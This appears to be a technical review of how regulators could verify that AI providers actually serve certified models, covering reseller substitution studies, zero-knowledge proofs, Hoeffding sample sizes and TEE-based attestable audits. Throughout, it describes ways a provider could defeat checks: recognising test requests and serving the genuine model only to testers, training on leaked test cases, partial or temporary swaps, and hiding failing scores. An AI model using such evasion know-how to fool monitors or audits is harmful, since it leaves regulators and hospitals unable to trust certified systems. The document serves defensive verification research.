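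In a more recent study of current models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices, and two of the ten that did not, for giving different answers from the official services. With so few resellers, the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. When they retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven, so a service that passes one test may fail a later one. Wu and colleagues cannot tell which model ran or why the answers differed.

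Established hosting companies are a closer comparison for a certified provider, and their services vary too. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed about as much as a different model would.

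Later researchers watched for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. They asked four of the companies about the changes; two did not answer, and two said they could not share details. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these. Both studies compared each service only with its own past, so neither shows whether the service ran the advertised model in the first place.

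### Innocent explanations

A difference in answers is weak evidence of fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes unintentional cases in its definition of model substitution. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) list updates, caching, routing, new hardware and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to reduce running costs) among the causes. An endpoint can appear healthy during these changes. Several of these causes have occurred in practice.

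| Cause | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | In 2024 the hosting company Together AI disclosed that it quantised models | Gao and colleagues |
| Planned replacement | In January 2026 Together AI announced that requests for one Mistral model would go to an entirely different one | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Server faults | In 2025 faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Chauvin and colleagues |
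| Altered hidden instructions | In 2025 the version of xAI's Grok on X ran with modified instructions on three occasions, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update | Chauvin and colleagues |

The reason for a mismatch matters when the regulator decides how to respond, but it makes little difference to the hospital in the earlier example. If a server fault sends the hospital's requests to the wrong model, the certificate no longer describes the system that ranks its patients.

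The certificate therefore has to specify how much variation it allows. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies, offer a definition that a certifier could adapt. For every input *x* in the agreed range of uses,

D(S(*x*), M\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

S(*x*) is the set of answers the service can give, with their probabilities, and M\*(*x*) is the same for the promised model. D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences. If the certificate does not fix D and ε, a provider that compresses its model can argue that it is still running the certified one, and the regulator will have trouble proving otherwise.

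### Why a certified provider would hide a change

The provider controls the whole product. Volkswagen supplied the software that ran its cars, and after receiving a request, an AI provider chooses which model answers it. The provider also knows the rules in detail, as Meta knew LMArena's, and can find loopholes in them. Swapping in a smaller model saves the provider money on every request.

Certification gives providers another reason to hide changes. Together AI could announce that it was replacing a model and risk little more than complaints. A certified provider that made the same announcement would prompt a new examination, which would cause delay and which it might fail, whereas a hidden change has no consequences until somebody finds it. Strict rules on retesting may therefore encourage concealment if detection is poor. This supports Elahi and colleagues' assumption in SFAIR that a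 cheating provider will act covertly.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) places provider behaviour on a scale. The scale runs from an honest company whose software produces slightly different answers to a provider that recognises test requests, answers them with the genuine model and gives everyone else a cheaper one. Volkswagen's cars did something similar when they detected an emissions test and turned on their full emission controls only for its duration.

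None of the measurements above establishes that a hosting company has done this, but they cannot rule it out either, because a provider that recognised the researchers' requests would have passed. The published failure rates may overstate dishonesty by including faults and harmless settings, and may also miss the providers that cheat most carefully.

### Defences the cases support

The Volkswagen case is strong evidence for measuring products in ordinary use. An AI certifier can approximate this by buying access through an ordinary customer account, without warning the provider, and sending requests that resemble real ones. It could also ask a hospital for a sample of past requests and answers, then put the same requests to its preserved copy of the model and compare the answers. The provider could not have singled those requests out as tests, because they were genuine when it answered them.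 But the certifier would need many requests, because a language model's answers vary, and a way to protect them, because patient records are confidential.

Even a good sample can miss a partial swap. In the hardest case that *API-TAIL* reports, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With 200 requests, the method never detected the swap when 10% of the service's traffic went to the older model, and detected it only 7% of the time when 25% did. Surprise checks can also miss a temporary swap that begins and ends between two of them. Ordinary product changes can block a test too. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require answers of at least 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from its GPT-4.1 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues used there.

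Independent testers found the problem in the Volkswagen case and in most of the AI measurements. Such testing can be cheap, with each of Gao and colleagues' audits costing less than a dollar. Testers' independence still needs checking. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no tested company saw the results before publication. Some resellers now advertise "model verification passed" badges, which customers cannot verify. Testers' verdicts therefore need a public register that links each one to a named service and date.

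Outsiders also lack the authority to inspect a provider's servers, so they can show that answers differ but cannot find out why. For a closed model, they can usually compare answers only with the provider's own official service, and if that service has changed, they have nothing to compare it with. Stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to the certified model, requires the provider's cooperation. Among the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. A regulator can make that cooperation a condition of the certificate.

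Penalties deter a provider only if it expects to get caught. If cheating earns a company *G* and the chance of detection is *p*, a fine must exceed *G*/*p* to make cheating unprofitable on average. At a 5% chance of detection, that is 20 times the gain. Volkswagen used its software for years even though the Clean Air Act already prohibited it. Fines also do little to deter sellers nobody can identify. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had already closed.

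A heavy fine for every difference would also punish honest faults. It would be fairer to penalise concealment most severely and require certified providers to log each change and explain any difference that a tester finds. Two hosting companies declined to share details with Chauvin and colleagues, which they were free to do, but a certified provider should be required to share them.

These cases support whistleblower protection less directly, since the public account of Volkswagen's exposure begins with road measurements, not an employee. Protection could still help because somebody inside the company usually knows about a deliberate swap and can explain the cause and intent, which outside tests cannot establish. But a small team may keep the secret, and staff may not realise that a routine compression setting has invalidated a certificate. The certifier also needs access to logs and servers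 to check an informant's report, so that it can act on a true accusation or clear a provider of a false one.

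## Certificates backed by zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer to show which model produced it, which outside testers cannot establish themselves. Certification based on these proofs does not require an honest provider or special hardware, but it does require the certifier to handle the test data correctly, and many published schemes are weak on this point.

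### From commitment to certified answer

For the AI system that ranks emergency patients, the protocol would run as follows:

1. The provider picks a random number *ρ* and sends the certifier a commitment *c* = Commit(*h*; *ρ*), which fixes the model *h*.
2. The certifier draws *n* patient records for which doctors have agreed on the right ranking, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model on the records and returns a zero-knowledge proof that it knows an *h* and a *ρ* that produce *c*, and that *h* gets no more than an agreed share of the records wrong.
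4. The certifier checks the proof and signs a certificate that contains *c*, the test result and the conditions of use.
5. For each new patient, the provider sends its answer with a second proof, which shows that the model behind *c* gives this answer for this patient's data. The hospital checks the proof and the certifier's signature.

The certifier never receives the weights. Unlike SFAIR's regulator, it stores only commitments, which are useless to a thief. However, it cannot inspect the weights for hidden triggers and has to judge the model by its answers alone.

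The proofs cover only what the provider committed to. When xAI's Grok ran with altered instructions in 2025, a proof about its weights would not have revealed the change. The commitment for a language model should therefore include its hidden instructions and settings as well as its weights.

### Who is malicious and who is merely curious

Cryptographers call a party malicious if it may break any rule of the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives.

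*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) assumes a malicious provider and an honest but curious regulator and client, who follow the protocol but try to learn private information from it. The regulator tests whether the model treats different groups of people equally well, then signs a hash of it, and the client checks that hash with every answer. Segal and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding, so they used secure computation, in which two parties run a program together without showing each other their inputs. This also hides the client's data from the provider, whereas in the five-step protocol above the provider sees every patient record.

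*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a scheme with no regulator. The provider publishes a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover, to show that its model reached a certain score on a benchmark. South and colleagues consider a provider that invents a score and one that earns its score honestly but then serves a different model. They compare the second to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They do not classify the user as malicious or curious, but the proofs hide the model's weights from everyone who reads them.

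South and colleagues' system needs no special hardware, but it needs public parameters that several people generate from secret random numbers. The proofs are secure as long as at least one of those people destroyed their secret. South and colleagues concede that a provider could train a model to do well on the benchmark and little else, and every proof would still be valid.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) starts from that weakness. In its threat model, a malicious provider can submit any weights and any training data, and may know some or all of the test cases in advance. The auditor, who acts as the certifier, is honest but curious.

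| Threat model | Provider | Certifier | User | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal and colleagues | Malicious | Honest but curious | Honest but curious | Secret, or public with random alterations |
| South and colleagues | Malicious | None, since anyone can check the proof | Not classified | Usually a public benchmark |
| Luck and colleagues | Malicious | Honest but curious | Outside the threat model | Fresh, drawn after the provider commits |

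Assuming that the certifier is honest is a strong assumption, because it means the certifier never leaks questions to a favoured provider, picks easy patients or signs without a proof. Luck and colleagues note that a stronger proof system would keep the provider's weights secret even from a certifier that broke the rules. A corrupt certifier could still sign a false certificate.

### Why the provider must commit first

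Luck and colleagues found that a provider could have a model certified at over 99% accuracy even though it scored under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptographic proof was valid, but it established the model's score only on one fixed set of cases, whereas a hospital needs to know how well the model will perform on future patients.

Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stronger definition of security. It keeps three familiar requirements: a good model should almost always pass, the provider cannot change the model after committing to it, and the certifier learns nothing about the model except that it passed. It adds that the provider must fail with high probability, whatever it does, if the model's true error exceeds an agreed limit. The true error is the model's error rate over the whole population the test cases come from.

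To meet this requirement, the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. If the provider fixes the model before the certifier draws cases at random, the certifier can bound how far the observed error is likely to be from the true error. But the model may depend on the cases if the provider knew them before committing to it. Others then can't rely on the observed error as an estimate of the true error.

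The provider therefore commits first, the certifier then samples the test cases, and the provider gives the proof last. Luck and colleagues show that a bad model can then pass only if either the random sample happens to make it look better than it is, or the provider breaks the proof system or the commitment. The certifier can make the first unlikely by using more cases, and sound cryptography makes the chance of the second negligible.

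The right order is not enough unless the test cases are new to the provider. A certifier that draws its records from a hospital archive the provider bought for training has lost independence before the protocol begins. Public benchmarks have the same problem, as do questions reused from an earlier test, because the provider saw them during that test's proof. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the data fresh: collecting new cases regularly, hiding the cases from the provider with secure computation, or testing continuously on real users' requests. All three add cost, and continuous testing gives no assurance before release.

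Segal and colleagues proposed another way to use public data, by altering each case at random before the test. In their experiments on three image collections, models trained on biased samples showed larger gaps between groups on the altered images than fairly trained models did. But the guarantee holds only if a model's unfairness shows up on altered data. A certifier cannot confirm this for a model it is not allowed to see, and the provider may know which alterations to expect.

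### Nine earlier schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that exploits the choice of data.

| Result | Schemes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof, P2NIA | The provider chooses or supplies the data behind the certificate |
| Vulnerable with public test data | zkCNN, ezDPS, a scheme for decision trees by Zhang and others | The designers suggest public test data, or do not say when the provider sees the data |
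| Resistant | FairProof, OATH, a scheme by Kang and others | The provider commits before seeing the test data, or the checks use clients' own requests |

The three schemes in the middle row are easy to repair because a certifier can use their proofs unchanged in the order commit, sample, prove. Confidential-DPproof certifies that the provider trained a model with a method that protects the privacy of people in the training data. It is harder to repair because the provider necessarily chooses that data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave an efficient version to future work.

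Even the resistant schemes come with proofs about only the cases they checked. Extending the result to other patients takes a separate statistical argument.

### How many test cases are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies that argument. Let *e* be the model's true error and *ê* its observed error on *n* independent cases. The one-sided version states that

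P(*e* − *ê* ≥ *δ*) ≤ exp(−2*nδ*²)

The left side is the chance that the test makes the model look better than it is by *δ* or more. If the certifier will accept a chance of at most *α*, it needs

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*δ*²)

For 99% confidence, *α* is 0.01 and ln(1/*α*) is about 4.605. A margin of 2 percentage points then requires 4.605 / 0.0008, or about 5,760 fresh cases. With 100 cases, the number SFAIR uses for each property, the margin is √(4.605 / 200), or about 15 points, so a model that got 95 of the 100 right might be right only about 80% of the time.

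| Margin at 99% confidence | Fresh cases needed |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 100 |
| 5 points | about 920 |
| 2 points | about 5,760 |
| 1 point | about 23,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Luck and colleagues use a stricter calculation, which also protects honest providers from failing by chance. With 10,000 cases and a *δ* of 2 percentage points, they keep the chance of wrongly passing a model and the chance of wrongly failing one each below 1 in 1,000. If the target error is 5%, the certifier passes any model with an observed error of up to 7%, and can promise that the true error is at most 9%. A regulator that wants to guarantee a true error of at most 5% has to set the target at 1%.

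Comparing groups of patients takes more data because the certifier needs enough cases from the smallest group. For the same *δ* and the same chance of a mistake, Luck and colleagues' formula requires about 10,400 cases from each of two groups. If one group makes up 5% of patients and the certifier samples at random, it needs roughly 207,000 records. Three of the six datasets that Segal and colleagues tested could not support a fairness certificate at any threshold they tried, because the samples were too small or the gaps between groups too large.

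Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A provider that submits 50 bad models, each with a 1% chance of passing, has up to a 39% chance that at least one passes. A certifier that allows ten attempts could set *α* at 0.001 for each, which keeps the overall chance below 1% but requires about 8,600 fresh cases for each attempt.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to the population the test cases came from. Suppose the certifier drew its patients from city hospitals in winter. If the provider then sells the system to a children's hospital, or a new virus changes who comes to the emergency department, the 2-point margin no longer applies, even though the model has not changed and every proof is still valid. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which uses the same inequality in its certification scheme, acknowledges that a material change in real-world conditions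 immediately invalidates the certified failure rate. The certificate therefore needs to name the population it covers, and somebody has to keep checking that the hospital's patients still resemble it.

An average error rate can also hide a rare disaster. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. A hidden trigger is such a weakness. They use aviation's failure rate of one in a billion per hour as their benchmark and propose Hoeffding's inequality for calculating the sample size. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula above gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases. Even a more efficient calculation, for a system that never fails during the test, gives 4.6 billion. Sampling can establish that a system is usually right, but not that it meets the aviation benchmark.

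In other respects the bound is too cautious. If a model made no errors in 5,760 cases, Hoeffding's inequality would still give an upper limit of 2% on the true error, whereas an exact calculation would give about 0.08%. Levy and Perl point out that this caution may lead a certifier to reject systems that are safe enough. There is always some chance, here 1%, that the true error exceeds the limit.

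### What the proofs cost

Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, though the proof took under three seconds to check. In November 2026, Solberg's *Sable* proved a 4,096-token computation by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for 6.4 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

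*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proving a computation is so much slower than running it. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs use exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights |
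|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, after a one-off commitment | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, as described by Solberg | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

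The figures come from different hardware and cover different statements, so they are only roughly comparable. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, which a hospital with 300 emergency patients a day would reach in under ten weeks. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks the whole answer against a looser standard.

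Some faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the method opens only selected paths through the network, and it reveals the weights along them.

At these proving speeds, the certification test is practical. If each of 5,760 cases took as long as *zkLLMPoT*'s 512-token challenge, one GPU would finish in about nine days. Committing to the 13-billion-parameter model would add roughly half an hour. Proving every answer after certification is a larger burden because it continues for as long as the system is in use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement for ordinary ways of running language models.

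Exact arithmetic also changes the model's outputs. Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, and in one test that version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The certifier has to test the version that the provider will serve, because results for the original do not apply to it.

### Refusals, delays and withdrawn certificates

A proof can expose a false answer, but a provider with something to hide could refuse to produce one or blame an overloaded server. Luck and colleagues reviewed a scheme by Kang and others in which the provider deposits money before the test and forfeits the deposit if it fails or refuses to prove the required accuracy. This gives the provider a reason to cooperate, but the forfeit does little to help a hospital that loses its ranking system.

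Slow proofs are a problem even when everyone is honest, because emergency staff cannot wait a minute and a half for each ranking. South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the provider answers at once and supplies the proof later. The hospital may then act on a false answer before the proof fails. The late proof is also slightly weaker evidence, because it shows that the certified model can produce the answer but not that the provider ran that model at the time.

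To save money, users could challenge only a random sample of past answers. If 10% of the answers differ from what the certified model would have given, 44 random challenges will catch at least one with 99% probability. In its hardest case, the statistical comparison in *API-TAIL* missed a swap of that size even with 200 requests. Sampling works only if the hospital keeps its records and the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. For a language model, the protocol also has to fix the random choices behind each answer so that the provider can reproduce it.

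Somebody has to pay for the challenges. South and colleagues propose rewarding users whose challenges expose a mismatch. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per proof, if one answer in 1,000 is false, the reward would have to be at least $64 to cover the cost of random challenges.

The five-step protocol has no step for revoking a certificate. If the certifier finds a dangerous fault and revokes its approval, the provider's model still matches the commitment and the old signature still passes the check. The hospital will keep accepting the model's answers unless it also consults an up-to-date list of revoked certificates.

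## Attestable Audits, where model and test both stay secret

A provider that learns the test questions can train on them, and a certifier that receives the weights can leak them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe protecting both sides as the problem of mutual privacy. SFAIR and the zero-knowledge schemes each protect only one side. SFAIR's regulator holds a copy of the provider's system, while a provider that proves its score in zero knowledge normally sees every question.

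In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which the provider loads its model weights and the certifier, which they call an auditor, loads its test into one TEE on a cloud host's machine. The TEE outputs only a score. The auditor shares the test only with the regulator, the provider shares its weights with nobody, and neither trusts the machine's owner.

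### Goals and adversaries

The design has six security goals.

| Goal | Meaning | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed record identifies the exact weights and model code | Hash of the model |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | Hash of the test code and questions |
| Confidentiality | Weights and test stay secret | Encryption with keys created inside the TEE |
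| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the TEE's software | Transparency log, published build scripts |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session survives into the next | A fresh TEE with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A user can tie an answer to the tested model | A signed record for each answer |

Schnabl and colleagues assume two adversaries. The network adversary can intercept, alter or forge messages, but the paper excludes denial of service. The physical and privileged adversary controls the machine and can copy its memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, and use side channels.

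This attacker is stronger than SFAIR's, which could not use side channels. The proposed defences are isolation and encrypted memory, but neither stops a side-channel attack. Once someone discovers such a flaw, users can reject attestations from the vulnerable software version, which protects later tests but not secrets that have already leaked.

The threat model doesn't list the provider or the certifier as adversaries, although each supplies code that could be hostile. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither party's code can interfere with the hashing and signing. The certifier's code could still hide pieces of the weights in the score, but the test may return only a single aggregated result, which limits how much can leak. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight contains 32 billion bits, so leaking all of it through a 64-bit score would take 500 million tests.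 If the certifier asked for a detailed report on every question, each test could leak much more.

### Prepare, audit, use

Each of the three steps starts a new TEE from a public software image. The TEE creates a key pair and places the public key in an attestation,

A = (*d*, PCR, σ)

PCR stands for the platform configuration registers, which hold hashes of the firmware and software that the TEE loaded. The software can add any data *d* to be signed, here the public key, and σ is a signature made with the TEE vendor's secret key. The provider compares the hashes with those of software it has approved and checks the signature. If both checks pass, it uses the public key to agree on a secret key with the TEE, then encrypts its model with that key. The host passes the encrypted file along but cannot read it.

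In the optional *prepare* step, the TEE decrypts the full model *M* and compresses it into a copy, *M*q, by storing the weights less precisely. It hashes both models, signs the hashes and publishes the attestation in the transparency log. It then returns the compressed model to the provider in encrypted form. Readers of the log learn that approved software made one model from the other, without seeing either.

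In the *audit* step, the provider sends the encrypted model to a new TEE. The certifier checks the TEE's attestation for itself and sends the test code and questions, encrypted with its own key. The TEE runs the test to get the score *R*. It then hashes the model and the test, signs an attestation that links them to *R*, publishes the score and the attestation in the log, and shuts down.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the score, but their pseudocode for this step signs only the two hashes and publishes *R* separately. In software written from that pseudocode, a network adversary could replace a failing score with a passing one without invalidating the signature. Adding *R* to the signed data fixes this, and the pseudocode for the next step does include it. Schnabl and colleagues warn that they left out other details that a real system needs, such as protection against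 replayed messages.

In the *use* step, another TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match. The hospital encrypts a patient's data *p* so that only the TEE can read it. The model produces an answer *x*. The TEE signs the model's hash, *p*, *x* and *R* together, then encrypts the answer and the signed record and sends them to the hospital. Neither the host nor the provider sees the patient's data. If the answer exposes a weakness in the test, the hospital can show the signed record to the regulator.

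Because the provider never sees the questions, the certifier can reuse them, which SFAIR's regulator cannot safely do. Reuse still has a limit, because the provider learns a little from every published score and can submit many slightly different models, then keep whichever does best. The log should reveal the repeated attempts, but only if every result reaches it. Excluding denial of service therefore weakens the integrity of the scores, because a host working for the provider can hold back failures if it can read scores on their way out. The certifier could prevent this by logging the start of each test and counting a missing result as a fail.

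### How a hospital checks an answer

The hospital's software would check five things:

1. The signature on the attestation traces back to the TEE vendor.
2. The hashes in the attestation match the published software image.
3. The attestation contains a random number that the hospital has just sent, so it is not a recording of an old session.
4. The log links the model's hash to the approved test, either directly or through a *prepare* entry, and the score is high enough.
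5. The signed record contains the patient data that the hospital sent and the answer that it received.

The first three are the standard checks for remote attestation, as described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). Bicakci adapts attestable audits to public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. In that setting, an auditor could confirm which model scored an application, but not whether the score was fair.

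The hospital sees only a hash of the test, so it has to take the test's quality on trust. If a certifier wrote an easy test for a favoured provider, all five checks would still succeed. The regulator, which has read the test, is the only party that could object.

Publishing a plain hash of the test has a small drawback. A thief selling a stolen copy could prove to buyers that it was genuine by showing that its hash matched the published one. A commitment would avoid this as long as its random number stayed secret.

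### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon's cloud business. The prototype ran on CPUs alone and had limited memory, so they compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside the TEE on two machines, and the 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

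| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

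The TEE itself slowed the model by about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine to give the TEE four cores. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, which was 110 times faster than the TEE. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU.

According to the paper's introduction and conclusion, the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the prices in the table imply about 48 times ($5.80 / $0.12). The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary processor with no TEE ($2.61 / $0.12). Adding the TEE multiplies that cost by 2.2, which brings the ratio to about 48.

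Even the corrected figure hardly matters for a one-off test, because a certifier can afford $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. But it matters a great deal for the *use* step, where a 40-token answer, about 30 words, would take 22 seconds, too slow for an emergency department. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version built on GPUs with TEE support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

### Certifying a compressed copy

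The *prepare* step lets a provider test a compressed copy of a model and deploy the full one. Schnabl and colleagues regard testing the copy as a valid approximation, but the log entry establishes only where the copy came from. Whether it behaves like the full model has to be tested separately.

Schnabl and colleagues tested copies compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits outside the TEE. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave similar results, with MMLU accuracies of 56.2% and 57.5% on the answers that the software could read, and 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. The 2-bit copy gave more answers that the software could not read, and 10 toxic answers.

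The GPU run is the only comparison with an uncompressed model, and it is hard to interpret. Its accuracy was 58.9%, 7.5 points higher than in the TEE, but it also used different software and a different limit on input length. The two accuracy figures may also treat unreadable answers differently. The TEE's accuracy was 57.4% without those answers, and the paper gives a second, unexplained figure of 54.6% for the GPU. If the 58.9% also leaves out unreadable answers, the gap on the same measure is only 1.5 points.

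The samples are also small. The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the three processor set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how it chooses words. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for 500 cases at 99% confidence, so a difference of one or two toxic answers is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

These results make it plausible that an honest provider's 4-bit copy is about as capable as the original. A dishonest provider, however, could look for weights whose harmful behaviour disappears when the TEE rounds them. Every hash and signature would be genuine, but the certificate would describe a model that no hospital uses. As with Sable's whole-number models, the certifier should test the version that the provider will serve. The protocol allows this, since the provider can deploy the compressed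 copy or, on suitable hardware, test the full model.

### GPUs and real secrets

In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners ran a confidential test without compressing the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe loading Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, into a TEE that combined an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute followed with its own private set. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the weights.

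OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the British AI safety institute used only public material. The model was GPT-2, which was already old, and the test data was a sample of a public dataset. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, wrote the software for both trials.

Trask and colleagues also address the problem that each party's code may be secret, which Schnabl and colleagues largely leave to the sandbox. They let a party hide parts of its code if the TEE can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, however, Google's software for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to remove, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would not be inspected.

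Trask and colleagues take their figure for the TEE's overhead, under 5%, from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. If it holds for large models, the overhead problem in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype nearly disappears. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Their procedure ends with the score, so a hospital cannot use it to check that later answers come from the tested model.

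*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a more general service that certifies models, datasets and software. Anyone can verify its certificates after the TEE has shut down. The model and data can stay secret, but the test code must be public. The service supports Nvidia's H100, but the largest language model in the paper's examples had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of Schnabl and colleagues' model. Each new audit scheme has needed its own custom protocol, so *Cove* offers reusable building blocks for audits with several parties. Its prototype runs on dstack, an open-source platform that supports the H100 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

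Scale remains the main technical limit. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so it has to be spread over many GPUs with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

### Trusting one hardware vendor or several

All of these designs depend on the TEE's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step separately on several vendors' hardware, so that each verifier can later choose which attestation to trust. *Dstack* (2025) makes this more practical with software containers that can move between vendors' TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that running on several TEEs gives each one the secrets, so a single broken TEE can leak them.

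A simple calculation shows how steep the trade-off is. Suppose an attacker can break each vendor's TEE with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *k* vendors, the chance that at least one leaks the secrets is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A verifier who insists that all *k* attestations support the result accepts a forged one only if the attacker has broken every TEE, which has probability *q*^*k*. For *q* = 5%:

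| Vendors | Chance that the secrets leak | Chance that a forged result passes, if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Real flaws are not fully independent, because vendors share design ideas, so the gain in integrity would be smaller than this.

The gain also depends on who chooses the attestation. A verifier who picks one vendor at random is no safer than with a single vendor. Choosing later helps if a flaw becomes public in the meantime, because the verifier can switch to an attestation from hardware that is still sound. But if the rules let the provider choose, a dishonest provider will present the attestation from the broken TEE, and each extra vendor then makes forgery easier. The regulator should therefore either require the vendors' attestations to agree, allowing for small random differences in score, or name the acceptable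 vendors itself.

Hospitals benefit from more reliable results, but the provider risks exposing its weights and the certifier risks exposing its questions. The certifier can reduce its risk by sending different questions to each TEE, so that one leak exposes only some of them. The provider can't split up its weights in the same way, because every TEE needs the whole model.

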